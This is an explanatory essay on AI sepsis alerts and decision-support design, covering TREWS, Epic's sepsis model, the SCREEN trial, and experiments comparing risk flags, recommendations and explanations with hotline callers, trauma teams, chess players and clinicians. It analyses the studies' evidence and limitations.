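The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine learning system from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked at a 285-bed hospital in the northeastern United States. The example below uses an invented patient but follows the steps described in the paper.

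A 70-year-old man is on a medical ward with pneumonia. TREWS calculates his risk of sepsis by comparing his history and latest measurements with patterns it learned from five years of records at three hospitals. It allows for long-term illnesses that can look like sepsis in the data. His risk is already high at midnight, but no alert appears, because the version at this hospital also requires a sign that an organ is failing. At 03:00 a blood test shows that his level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has doubled, and the alert appears.

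The TREWS page shows the doctor a list of the measurements in the model, with their values and a star beside the most important ones. To choose the stars, the software replaces each value in turn with the average for all patients and recalculates the risk. Say the man's risk is 0.60. It would be 0.35 with an average creatinine and 0.52 with an average heart rate. Creatinine changes the risk by 0.25 and heart rate by only 0.08, so creatinine is more likely to get a star. The page doesn't show the doctor these calculations.

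The list lets the doctor check the detected signal against the patient. It doesn't show how often alerts like this one are right. The method can also miss important measurements because it changes one value at a time. If two measurements carry much the same information, replacing either one barely changes the estimated risk, so both may go without a star even though the pair matters a lot.

The doctor then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. The same page has a section for managing treatment, where the doctor can place orders, and a section for the nurse's assessment. Nurses can see everything on the page but can't place orders.

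TREWS later ran at five hospitals for two years. It screened 469,419 patient encounters, raised 31,591 alerts (about one for every 15 encounters) and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. By comparison, Henry and colleagues note that staff typically respond to 6% to 45% of alerts from such systems, unless the hospital employs people specifically to respond to them.

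### What the users of TREWS said

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. All of them preferred it to the hospital's previous sepsis alert, a fixed rule that went off when a patient had at least two general signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction. One doctor called the old alert irritating because it prompted staff to repeat a blood test each time they opened the patient's chart, even after they had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

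None of the 20 fully understood how TREWS worked. Some wrongly believed that, like the old alert, it checked whether readings had crossed fixed thresholds. They didn't think understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features like the starred measurements. They had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients. Recommendations from colleagues helped, as did studies of its accuracy and meetings where they could question the team that installed it.

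The doctors did not need an explanation of the model's calculations, but they wanted symptoms they could see for themselves, so the development team made TREWS wait for organ dysfunction before alerting them. The alert comes later as a result, but a doctor can verify it, and Henry and colleagues think this probably helped staff accept the system. They warn that doctors may reject a prediction that comes too early to check.

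That warning matters more now because developers compete to detect sepsis early. Bayesian Health claims that TREWS, the system it sells, can detect sepsis nearly 2 to 48 hours faster than traditional methods, according to Healthcare Dive. A doctor who examines a patient two days before any symptoms will see a patient who looks fine. The clinicians suggested that they might be persuaded to act at that stage by evidence from clinical trials, or by the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis, but a designer can't put either on the alert screen.

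These interviews are weak evidence that the stars had no effect. A doctor who glances at a starred creatinine value and then orders antibiotics may not remember the star six months later. The hospital was also unusually well supported, since the installation team attended staff meetings and adjusted the system on request. Some of the interviewers' colleagues had built TREWS, including Suchi Saria, who founded Bayesian Health, so users may have been polite about it.

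### Deaths after prompt responses

The best-known claim about TREWS comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, which followed patients at several hospitals after the system went live. Medical Device Network reports that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when doctors responded to the alert promptly. Because patients weren't randomly assigned to a prompt or a late response, whatever led doctors to respond quickly may also have affected who survived.

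An invented example shows how large this problem could be. In it, 10,000 patients have sepsis and an alert, and responding to the alert makes no difference to any of them. In 6,000 the signs are clear, and 10% die. In the other 4,000 the signs are vague, perhaps because the patients are old and frail and never develop a fever, and 16% die. Doctors respond promptly to 80% of the alerts for patients with clear signs and 40% of those for patients with vague signs.

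| | Clear signs | Vague signs | All | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 4,800 patients, 480 deaths | 1,600 patients, 256 deaths | 6,400 patients, 736 deaths | 11.5% |
| Late response | 1,200 patients, 120 deaths | 2,400 patients, 384 deaths | 3,600 patients, 504 deaths | 14% |

The patients who get a prompt response are 18% less likely to die, even though the response prevented no deaths. This is called confounding, where a third factor, here how clear the signs are, affects both the response and the outcome.

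Researchers can correct for differences that appear in the records, such as age or blood pressure, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looked grey and confused. Staffing is another problem, because patients on a quiet night with enough nurses get both faster responses to alerts and better care overall. Unless researchers allow for early deaths, a patient who dies an hour after the alert, before anyone has evaluated it, is also counted as having had a late response, however good his care was.

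Some of these biases could instead make the benefit look too small. If doctors hurry to the patients who look worst, the prompt group will contain more people who were likely to die, and the true benefit may be larger than 18%. The study can't be used to determine which bias is stronger. It provides even less evidence about the explanation, because every doctor saw the same kind of list with the same kind of stars.

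News reports have presented the result as plain cause and effect. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats a claim from Johns Hopkins that the tool "has already reduced deaths by nearly 20%". The article followed the FDA's letter of 30 April 2026, which cleared the "Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device" as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market (FDA, 2026). The FDA treats time-critical sepsis software as a medical device, but this kind of clearance doesn't require the company to show that the alert saves lives.

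### The Epic model and alert fatigue

Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5.

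Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is partly true, but a higher threshold also misses more cases. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers objects in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's definition used only billing codes.

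Another problem was that the model did best once doctors already suspected sepsis. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that it scored 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably areas under the ROC curve, so 53% is barely better than guessing. One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. An alert from such a model could accurately show "antibiotics started at 14:00" as its reason and still be useless to the doctor who had started them.

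The same commentary reports that the model missed two-thirds of cases, and that in 2023 staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts. It attributes the low rate to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failings. The 13% isn't directly comparable with the 89% for TREWS, because acknowledging an alert is different from entering an evaluation and the hospitals differed, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to definitions.

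Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Epic said that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health organisations still had the original. The first large independent test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, using thresholds that catch 60% of sepsis cases. The new model was better at every site. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

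| New Epic model, at 60% sensitivity | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients flagged per 100 (calculated) | 19 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A nurse who has just changed hospitals therefore can't tell from the score alone whether it is high enough to trigger an alert.

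The figures in the last two rows differ because they measure different things. If the model flags a patient on Monday and he develops sepsis on Thursday, he counts as a success in the third row, while Monday's alert counts as a false alarm in the fourth. The third row is useful to a hospital drawing up a list of patients to watch, but a nurse deciding whether to leave another patient and go to this one now needs the fourth. If she works three 12-hour shifts a week at the Michigan hospital and gets one alert per shift, an alert will lead her to a patient who is about to develop sepsis roughly once every 12 weeks, so it would be understandable if she started responding a little more slowly.

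Hospitals can reduce alerts by silencing repeats. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for eight hours produces 32 high scores. Silencing repeats for eight hours reduces these to one alert. Wong and colleagues found that this cut the burden substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

Other details make the new figures less impressive. The model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no count. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of all cases. The definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, that alert may count as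 correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change when the new model replaced the old one. They didn't study whether the new model reduces deaths.

### A simple rule in a randomized trial

The best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a much simpler system. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which ran on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of the three signs on a short checklist called qSOFA: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

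The alert has no hidden calculation to explain, so a nurse who knows the checklist knows what set it off and can check all three signs in a couple of minutes.

For the first two months, the software recorded alerts on every ward but hid them from staff. Every two months after that, five more wards, chosen at random, began to see their alerts, until all 45 did. This design, called a stepped wedge, deals with the main weakness of the TREWS study. The researchers compared all patients on wards with visible alerts with all patients on wards with hidden ones, whether or not anyone responded, so a doctor's judgement about which patients needed a quick response couldn't affect which group they were in.

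Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards where staff could see the alerts, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). After an alert, staff on those wards were also more likely to test patients' lactate, which helps show how severe sepsis is, and to order intravenous fluids. These responses make the result more believable because they could plausibly have saved lives.

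The design has its own weakness, because wards only ever changed from hidden alerts to visible ones. Most of the visible alerts therefore came later in the trial, and anything else that changed over those two years could distort the comparison. For example, the trial's *Statistical analysis plan* notes that the hospitals gave some wards over to COVID-19 patients. The groups may also have differed in how ill they were. HealthDay reports that, among the trial's 60,055 patients, 14.6% of the screening group triggered an alert, compared with 17.6% of the other group. The analysis has to correct for such differences, and corrections are never perfect. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of prompt and late responders.

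| System | Alerts | What staff did | Evidence on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | About 7 per 100 encounters | Evaluated 89% of alerts, 53% within an hour | Fewer after prompt responses; not randomized |
| New Epic model | 5 to 19 patients flagged per 100 | Not studied | Not studied |
| SCREEN's checklist alert | 15 patients per 100 | Ordered more lactate tests and fluids | Fewer in a randomized trial |

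SCREEN's alert helped even though it went off for a larger share of patients than the new Epic model would flag at two of its four sites. Frequent alerts make fatigue more likely, but evidently staff can still respond to them.

According to NEJM, the Saudi hospitals sent the alert to both the patient's nurse and the physician, expected them to acknowledge it and document what they found, and trained ward staff in how to respond. The trial compared this whole package with no visible alert, so it can't show which part mattered. Research on manual screening has the same problem. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a 2026 review, found that 11 of its 17 studies introduced screening together with something else, most often a new treatment protocol.

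### What gets a patient treated

Who receives the alert matters because few people on a ward can carry out the whole treatment. *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* describes a typical division of labour. After a positive screen, the nurse notifies the doctor and can start the sepsis "bundle", a standard set of steps, by drawing blood for lactate and cultures. But she can't start antibiotics until a doctor orders them. If the alert reaches only her and the doctor takes 40 minutes to call back, explaining the signal won't shorten the wait. Alerting both at once, as SCREEN did, at least lets the doctor start thinking about antibiotics while the nurse draws the blood.

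Tampa General Hospital in Florida sends its alerts to a rapid response team, which decides on treatment. This makes sense because the team has the skills and authority to act and isn't busy with several other patients. The hospital says its system, built with the software company Palantir, has halved sepsis deaths since 2021. At the University of California, San Diego, sepsis deaths fell by 17% after two emergency departments introduced a model called COMPOSER. IBTimes UK presents these results as proof that the tools work.

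Both results compare patients before and after the change, which can mislead even when every number is correct. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 sepsis patients a year, of whom 140 die. A new alert then leads doctors to diagnose 200 milder cases as sepsis that they would previously have recorded as simple infections, and 4 of those patients die. The death rate falls from 14% to 12%, a relative drop of 14%, even though the alert saved no one.

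*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had sepsis alerts. NIHR ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that patients in London flagged by a digital alert had 14% lower in-hospital mortality and were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. So many results in the same direction probably reflect some real benefit, but its size is uncertain.

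Randomized trials of machine learning alerts remain rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of its 11 studies measured what happened to care or patients after the software went live. In one of these, a cluster-randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with alerts got antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% with usual care. By three hours the difference had narrowed to 5.5 points. The alert seems to have sped up treatment that many of the patients would have received anyway.

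A 2026 trial changed doctors' behaviour somewhat more without any bedside alert. At two academic emergency departments, a large language model reviewed sepsis patients' records and gave doctors quick feedback on whether they had met SEP-1, the American quality measure for sepsis care. Compliance was 82.9% in the group that got feedback and 70.1% in the other, according to a press release from Clairyon (2026), which sells the software. Higher compliance doesn't necessarily mean that more patients survived, and the company has an interest in presenting its trial well. The intervention is still instructive because it relied on doctors knowing that someone would check whether they had completed the steps.

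The evidence suggests that staff act on an alert when it reaches someone who can treat the patient, the hospital expects a response, and the next steps are ready to order. Enough alerts also need to be correct for staff to keep trusting the system, and staff need to be able to check the patient's signs. Showing the readings behind an alert helps them do this. There is much less evidence that doctors need to know how the model weighed those readings, and TREWS users mostly said they didn't need to.

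No trial described here varied the stated reasons while keeping everything else the same, but such a trial wouldn't be hard to run. A hospital could show half its doctors the TREWS page with starred measurements and the other half the same page without stars. Detecting a rise in prompt evaluations from 53% to 58% would take about 1,600 alerts in each group if the responses were independent. TREWS produced that many in under three months. The real number would be higher because one doctor's responses resemble each other, but it would still be manageable. The researchers would also have to find out which patients had sepsis. Otherwise, stars that only made doctors confirm every alert faster would look like a success.

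## Reporting a risk or recommending an action: a crisis hotline, a trauma room and chess

Hospitals that installed sepsis alerts usually changed several things at once, so their results can't show how much an alert's wording matters. Three experiments come closer to isolating the effect of wording by comparing a descriptive output with a prescriptive one. Neither type was better in all three, partly because the advice was much more reliable in some experiments than in others.

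### Police or medical help

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or the police in each case. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. A violent patient can injure a medical crew, but sending the police to a man who isn't violent can put him at risk.

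For each participant, the researchers randomly chose whether the man in an emergency was white or African-American and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. Most participants also saw advice from a language model. One version was equally likely to suggest calling the police whatever the man's race or religion, while the other was much more likely to suggest it for African-American or Muslim men. The researchers made the biased version by training GPT-2, an early language model, on only 2,000 short example sentences.

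The prescriptive wording was "our model thinks you should call for police help", while the descriptive wording was "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". Participants in the descriptive groups saw no flag when the model favoured medical help.

The results are odds ratios, which show how much a factor multiplies the odds of calling the police. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Each cell gives the clinicians' ratio first, then the non-experts'. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

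| Group | Participants | Man is African-American | Man is Muslim | Model favours police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 102 / 108 | 0.84 / 1.10 | 0.85 / 0.73 | |
| Unbiased model, recommendation | 87 / 114 | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 1.07 | 2.74* / 2.87* |
| Biased model, recommendation | 90 / 103 | 1.54* / 1.55* | 1.49* / 1.72* | 2.82* / 3.82* |
| Unbiased model, flag | 80 / 94 | 0.99 / 1.14 | 1.01 / 0.78 | 1.57* / 1.18 |
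| Biased model, flag | 79 / 97 | 1.12 / 1.02 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.99 |

Suppose a clinician would call the police for 30% of hotline calls like this one, which is odds of 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. A recommendation from the biased model multiplies the odds by 2.82, to 1.21, so she calls them 55% of the time. After a flag from the same model, she calls them 27% of the time, which is practically unchanged from 30%.

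Participants without AI showed no detectable bias. Those who got recommendations from the biased model became more likely to call the police on African-American and Muslim men, and clinical experience didn't noticeably reduce this effect. Participants who got flags from the same model showed no such bias.

This is surprising because the two wordings contained almost the same information. Anyone who knows that the police are meant for violent patients can infer from a flag for violence that the recommendation is to call them. Participants who saw only the flag had to make that inference themselves, and apparently many used their own judgement when they did.

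### The cost of a weaker signal

The evidence that flags made people follow the model less is stronger than the evidence that they made decisions fairer. Among clinicians, the odds ratio for African-American men fell from 1.54 with recommendations to 1.12 with flags. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives p = 0.25 for that difference, so it could easily be chance. The differences for Muslim men are more convincing (p = 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for non-experts). Both groups also followed the biased model less often with flags, and that drop is far too large to be chance.

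With the unbiased model, too, non-experts followed recommendations but made little use of flags. In the example above, a non-expert who starts at 30% would call the police 55% of the time after a recommendation and 34% after a flag. If the model had been good at spotting violent patients, non-experts shown only flags would have missed most of the benefit.

Clinicians seem to have done better, because they followed the unbiased flags to some extent and ignored the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased flags implied. Responding to flags this selectively would be ideal, but the difference between the two odds ratios, 1.57 and 0.87, is borderline statistically significant.

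The study measured bias and adherence but didn't score whether each call needed the police. It stated race and religion outright, for example by saying that a man had taken no drugs because he was a practising Muslim, so participants may have guarded against prejudice more carefully than they would after hearing a name or an accent on a real call.

Neither wording included the details of the call that suggested violence. A flag that quoted the caller, such as "he says he has a knife", would have given participants something to check. It might also have exposed the biased model, which would often have had nothing to quote except the man's race or religion. But a language model's stated reasons don't always match what caused its output, so the flag would also need some evidence that the quoted words triggered it.

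### Two minutes to treat an injured child

In the trauma-room experiment, the display that recommended an action had the better results. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems. Each participant saw 12 simulated cases based on injured children treated at a Washington hospital, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. A voice read out the ambulance crew's report and the examination findings, which took 91 seconds on average. Participants could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the reading ended.

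They had no AI support in three cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice read them out, highlighted the abnormal ones and used colour to show changes in vital signs. In the other six, the same display added a recommendation and an estimated risk for each treatment once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, and made 9 of each participant's 12 recommendations correct.

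Decisions were more likely to be correct when the AI gave both information and recommendations than when there was no AI (odds ratio 1.80, p = 0.01). Information alone did not differ significantly from no AI (1.26, p = 0.33) or from information plus recommendations (1.44, p = 0.15).

| Support | Correct, if final answer came during the report | Correct, if final answer came after it |
|---|---|---|
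| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Each case included a borderline decision, and without AI the providers did little better than chance.

These results don't show that information is useless without a recommendation. For a provider who is right 56% of the time unaided, the confidence interval for accuracy with information alone runs from 50% to 72%, so the information might have slightly reduced accuracy or greatly improved it. The experiment also collected half as many decisions with information alone as with recommendations.

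In the table's first column, the answers that participants settled on during the report were right 55% of the time with one display and 64% with the other, even though the displays were identical until the recommendation appeared. Part of the gap comes from how the table sorts answers. If a participant gave a wrong answer during the report and corrected it after seeing the recommendation, the table counts that answer in the second column instead of the first, which raises the first column's accuracy. Chance may account for the rest of the gap, in which case some of the apparent benefit of recommendations was also due to chance.

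The recommendations also changed few answers directly. In a third of the decisions, participants had moved to the next case before the recommendation appeared. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 of the 203 decisions where they saw a correct recommendation, and to a wrong answer in 2 of the 71 where they saw an incorrect one. Across these 274 decisions, they were right 61% of the time, while accepting every recommendation would have made them right 74% of the time. So some participants probably gave the advice too little weight, and over-reliance wasn't the main problem.

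Those who used the recommendations often treated them as a reason to reconsider. One emergency physician valued a recommendation that differed from their own plan even when it was wrong, because it forced them to stop and think. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some of the 12 didn't trust the system because nobody had told them how it was trained. In a survey during the design stage, though, only 3 of 19 physicians wanted the display to show details of the model's performance, while 17 wanted it to recommend interventions.

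When an AI recommends an action, an operator who decides against it may also have to answer for ignoring the recommendation if things go wrong. Several participants worried that this could lead to legal trouble or distrust within the team, and one surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI as a junior doctor. If the screen shows "transfuse" rather than "blood pressure falling", a doctor who decides against a transfusion is overruling the AI as well as making a clinical judgement, and her decision to overrule it may be on record.

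### Value judgements in a flag

According to what philosophers of science call the argument from inductive risk, even flagging a risk involves a value judgement, so the operator doesn't make all of them. Evidence rarely makes a claim certain, so anyone who asserts the claim has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to get the claim wrong.

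The hotline's flag is a good example. If missing a violent patient is nine times as bad as raising a needless flag, the model should flag every call with a chance of violence above

1 / (1 + 9) = 10%.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should wait until the chance of violence passes 50%. A call handler who reads "flagged for risk of violence" can't tell which of these the designers chose, though she would probably respond quite differently to the two.

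Showing the probability and letting the handler set her own threshold would remove one value judgement, but others would remain. Somebody still decided to predict whether the patient would be violent and not, for example, whether the police would hurt him. In the trauma room, the designers decided which injuries to show and which readings to highlight, and one surgical resident worried that the summary could emphasise the wrong information. A bare risk level can also be hard to use. One physician said that "medium risk" would leave them wondering whether the system was recommending treatment.

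The argument shows that a descriptive system isn't neutral, but not that flags and recommendations are equally dangerous. The hotline participants followed a biased recommendation far more often than a biased flag, although both rested on the same value judgements. The best response is probably to disclose the threshold, as in "flagged because the estimated risk of violence is above 10%".

### Critical moments in chess

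In chess, an AI can give advice that is almost never wrong. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues used chess to study whether good advice can have drawbacks. They recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, to play full games. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments as important without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

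Players who saw the best move did best at that moment, but on later moves without help they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who saw only the flag slowed down and thought harder. They improved less at the critical moment but also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none.

The researchers' article on the experiment gives only one effect size. The flag gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of naming the move, and weaker players gained less from the flag. *Stefanos Poulidis CV* lists the study as a 2025 working paper, so it may not have been peer reviewed yet. The direction of the effects is useful evidence, but without their sizes we can't tell whether the decline in later play cancelled most of the gain or only a little of it.

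Unlike the flag on the hotline, the flag in this experiment indicates only that this move matters and gives no finding about the position. That is valuable in chess because a player has to decide where to spend her thinking time. An expert who knows there is something to find will often find it, but a beginner may look just as hard and see nothing. The flag would also lose its value if it appeared on every move.

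Good advice did not narrow the gap between stronger and weaker chess players in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, a 2025 study of tournament players. Participants judged positions and could revise their answers after seeing another player's.

### When the best move is bad advice

Poulidis and colleagues think players who were told which move to make put in less effort and were less prepared for what came next. One participant quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* admitted to getting lazy and trusting the moves without calculating.

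Laziness alone doesn't easily explain why those players took longer over their later moves. They may have been doing the thinking they had skipped earlier, or the AI's moves may have led to positions they didn't know how to play.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, start from this second possibility. A chess engine picks the move that is best if perfect moves follow it, but a human has to play those moves. They therefore calculate the benefit of a single piece of advice as

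gain from move *a* = *Q*(*a*) − *V*,

where *Q*(*a*) is the player's expected result if she plays *a* and then continues in her usual way, and *V* is her expected result if she chooses this move herself too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a club player would win 50% of the time with the move she would choose herself. If she plays move A, she must then find three precise moves in a row to win, and otherwise she loses. If she finds each one 70% of the time, she wins 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. Move B is less ambitious, and she would win 55% of the time with it. The engine recommends A because it would find all three moves, but following that advice lowers her chance of winning by 16 percentage points, whereas B would raise it by 5. A master who finds each precise move 95% of the time would win 86% of the time with A, and should probably play it.

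Narayanan and colleagues estimated these values for real players by training a model on 256 million positions from online games. They then ran an experiment with 20 players and 600 games. Moves chosen for the player's own level significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players, and worked about as well as the engine's moves for strong players. The sample is small, but the results match the theory's predictions.

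The same problem could arise on a ward. A treatment that works best when somebody adjusts the dose every 15 minutes may be worse than a simpler one if the nurse has seven other patients. A recommendation based on the best possible care would then be for a treatment she could start but not carry through.

### After the help stops

Advice can also affect decisions in later cases, when the system is down or fails to flag something. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 11% fewer items a minute than those who hadn't (3.42 against 3.86). But people who find the puzzles difficult are more likely to ask for help, so the difference doesn't show that the help made them worse.

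Other studies varied the kind of help people got. According to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), Bastani and colleagues found that people with unrestricted access to a chatbot performed better while they had it but worse afterwards. Help designed for teaching, which left some of the thinking to learners, avoided much of this harm. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned more with an AI that gave explanations but no recommendations than with no AI. Those who got recommendations after making their own decision learned no more than people with no AI.

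These findings fit the chess result, but they come from learners and from volunteers doing short tasks. An experienced nurse can already read a blood pressure chart and may lose that skill slowly or not at all. A new nurse who has always had the system might never fully learn to read one, but that would take years to show up in a study.

### Which wording suits which decision

A simple model explains a good part of why the experiments differ. Suppose the system is right in a share *a* of cases and the operator's own judgement in a share *u*. She adopts the system's answer in a share *r* of cases if it recommends an action, and in a smaller share *f* if it only raises a flag. Otherwise she uses her own judgement. Recommending the action then changes her accuracy, compared with the flag, by

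(*r* − *f*) × (*a* − *u*).

So naming the action helps when the system is more accurate than the operator and hurts when it is less accurate. In the trauma room, the system was right 75% of the time and unaided providers about 56%. If recommendations made providers adopt the system's answer 40 percentage points more often than flags would, their accuracy would rise by 0.4 × 19, or about 8 points. With the same unaided accuracy and the same increase in adoption, a biased hotline model that was right only 45% of the time would lower accuracy by about 4 points. Experts have a higher *u*, which is one reason chess masters lost little when they got only a flag.

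The model leaves out later decisions. If naming the action makes each of the next four decisions 2 points less accurate, those losses cancel the trauma room's 8-point gain. The omission matters little on a hotline, where sending the police to one man doesn't change the next call, but a patient with sepsis needs a series of decisions through the night, each depending on the last.

It also treats *u* as fixed, although a flag can raise *u* by making the operator think harder, which takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision. When only seconds remain, a reliable command is usually best, as with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners.

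A system could use both wordings in turn. At 02:40 it could show the nurse the falling blood pressure and let her judge it. If the pressure was still falling ten minutes later and nobody had recorded a check, the system could tell her to call the rapid response team. It would have more data by then, so its recommendation should be more accurate. The delay would have to be short, since a third of the recommendations in the trauma experiment came after the participant had moved on. None of the three experiments tested a sequence like this, or a display that listed several options with the time left for each.

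## Doctors advised by AI that is sometimes wrong

The hotline and trauma-room experiments compared ways of wording an AI's output, but participants were not told how the AI had reached its conclusion. Other researchers have given doctors AI advice with and without reasons, and some of that advice was wrong. Their experiments test the main safety argument for explanations, which is that a doctor who sees bad reasons for a wrong answer will reject the answer.

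### A heatmap of the wrong evidence

Between April 2022 and January 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) had caused it. Without AI help, they were right 73% of the time. In later cases they also saw an AI's rating for each diagnosis. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI had relied on.

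In half of the cases with AI, the ratings came from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, which is common in old age. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the rating.

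| Change from unaided accuracy | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heatmaps may have had no effect, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss.

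The table also shows how rare biased ratings must be for the AI to help on balance. Without heatmaps, the gains and losses cancel out when the share of biased ratings is

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%.

With heatmaps, the figure is 33%. The improvement would be useful if real, but it rests on two small differences that could both be due to chance.

Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A coloured patch over a rib could mark the bone or the lung behind it. A clinician who reads it correctly still has to work out that the model is using bone density as a proxy for age. A sentence such as "this rating depends mainly on the patient's age" would have spared clinicians that step, but the researchers didn't test one.

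### Drug doses in intensive care

Many treatment decisions, unlike diagnoses, have no right answer that researchers can score. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) examines one such decision, how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give patients with sepsis. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each reviewed 16 patients. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses along with the patient data that had influenced them most.

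The AI's advice changed doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour when it came without reasons and 85 when it came with them. The change in vasopressor dose was the same either way. Doctors who rated the reasons as more useful didn't follow the advice more closely, so asking doctors whether an explanation helps them is a poor way to judge whether it does.

Several doctors said that the reasons didn't look physiologically plausible. But a system might be valuable when it finds patterns that doctors don't know about, and an accurate explanation of such a pattern may look like a mistake to them. The experiment shows how much the advice influenced doctors, but it can't show whether the reasons helped them reject bad advice, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients.

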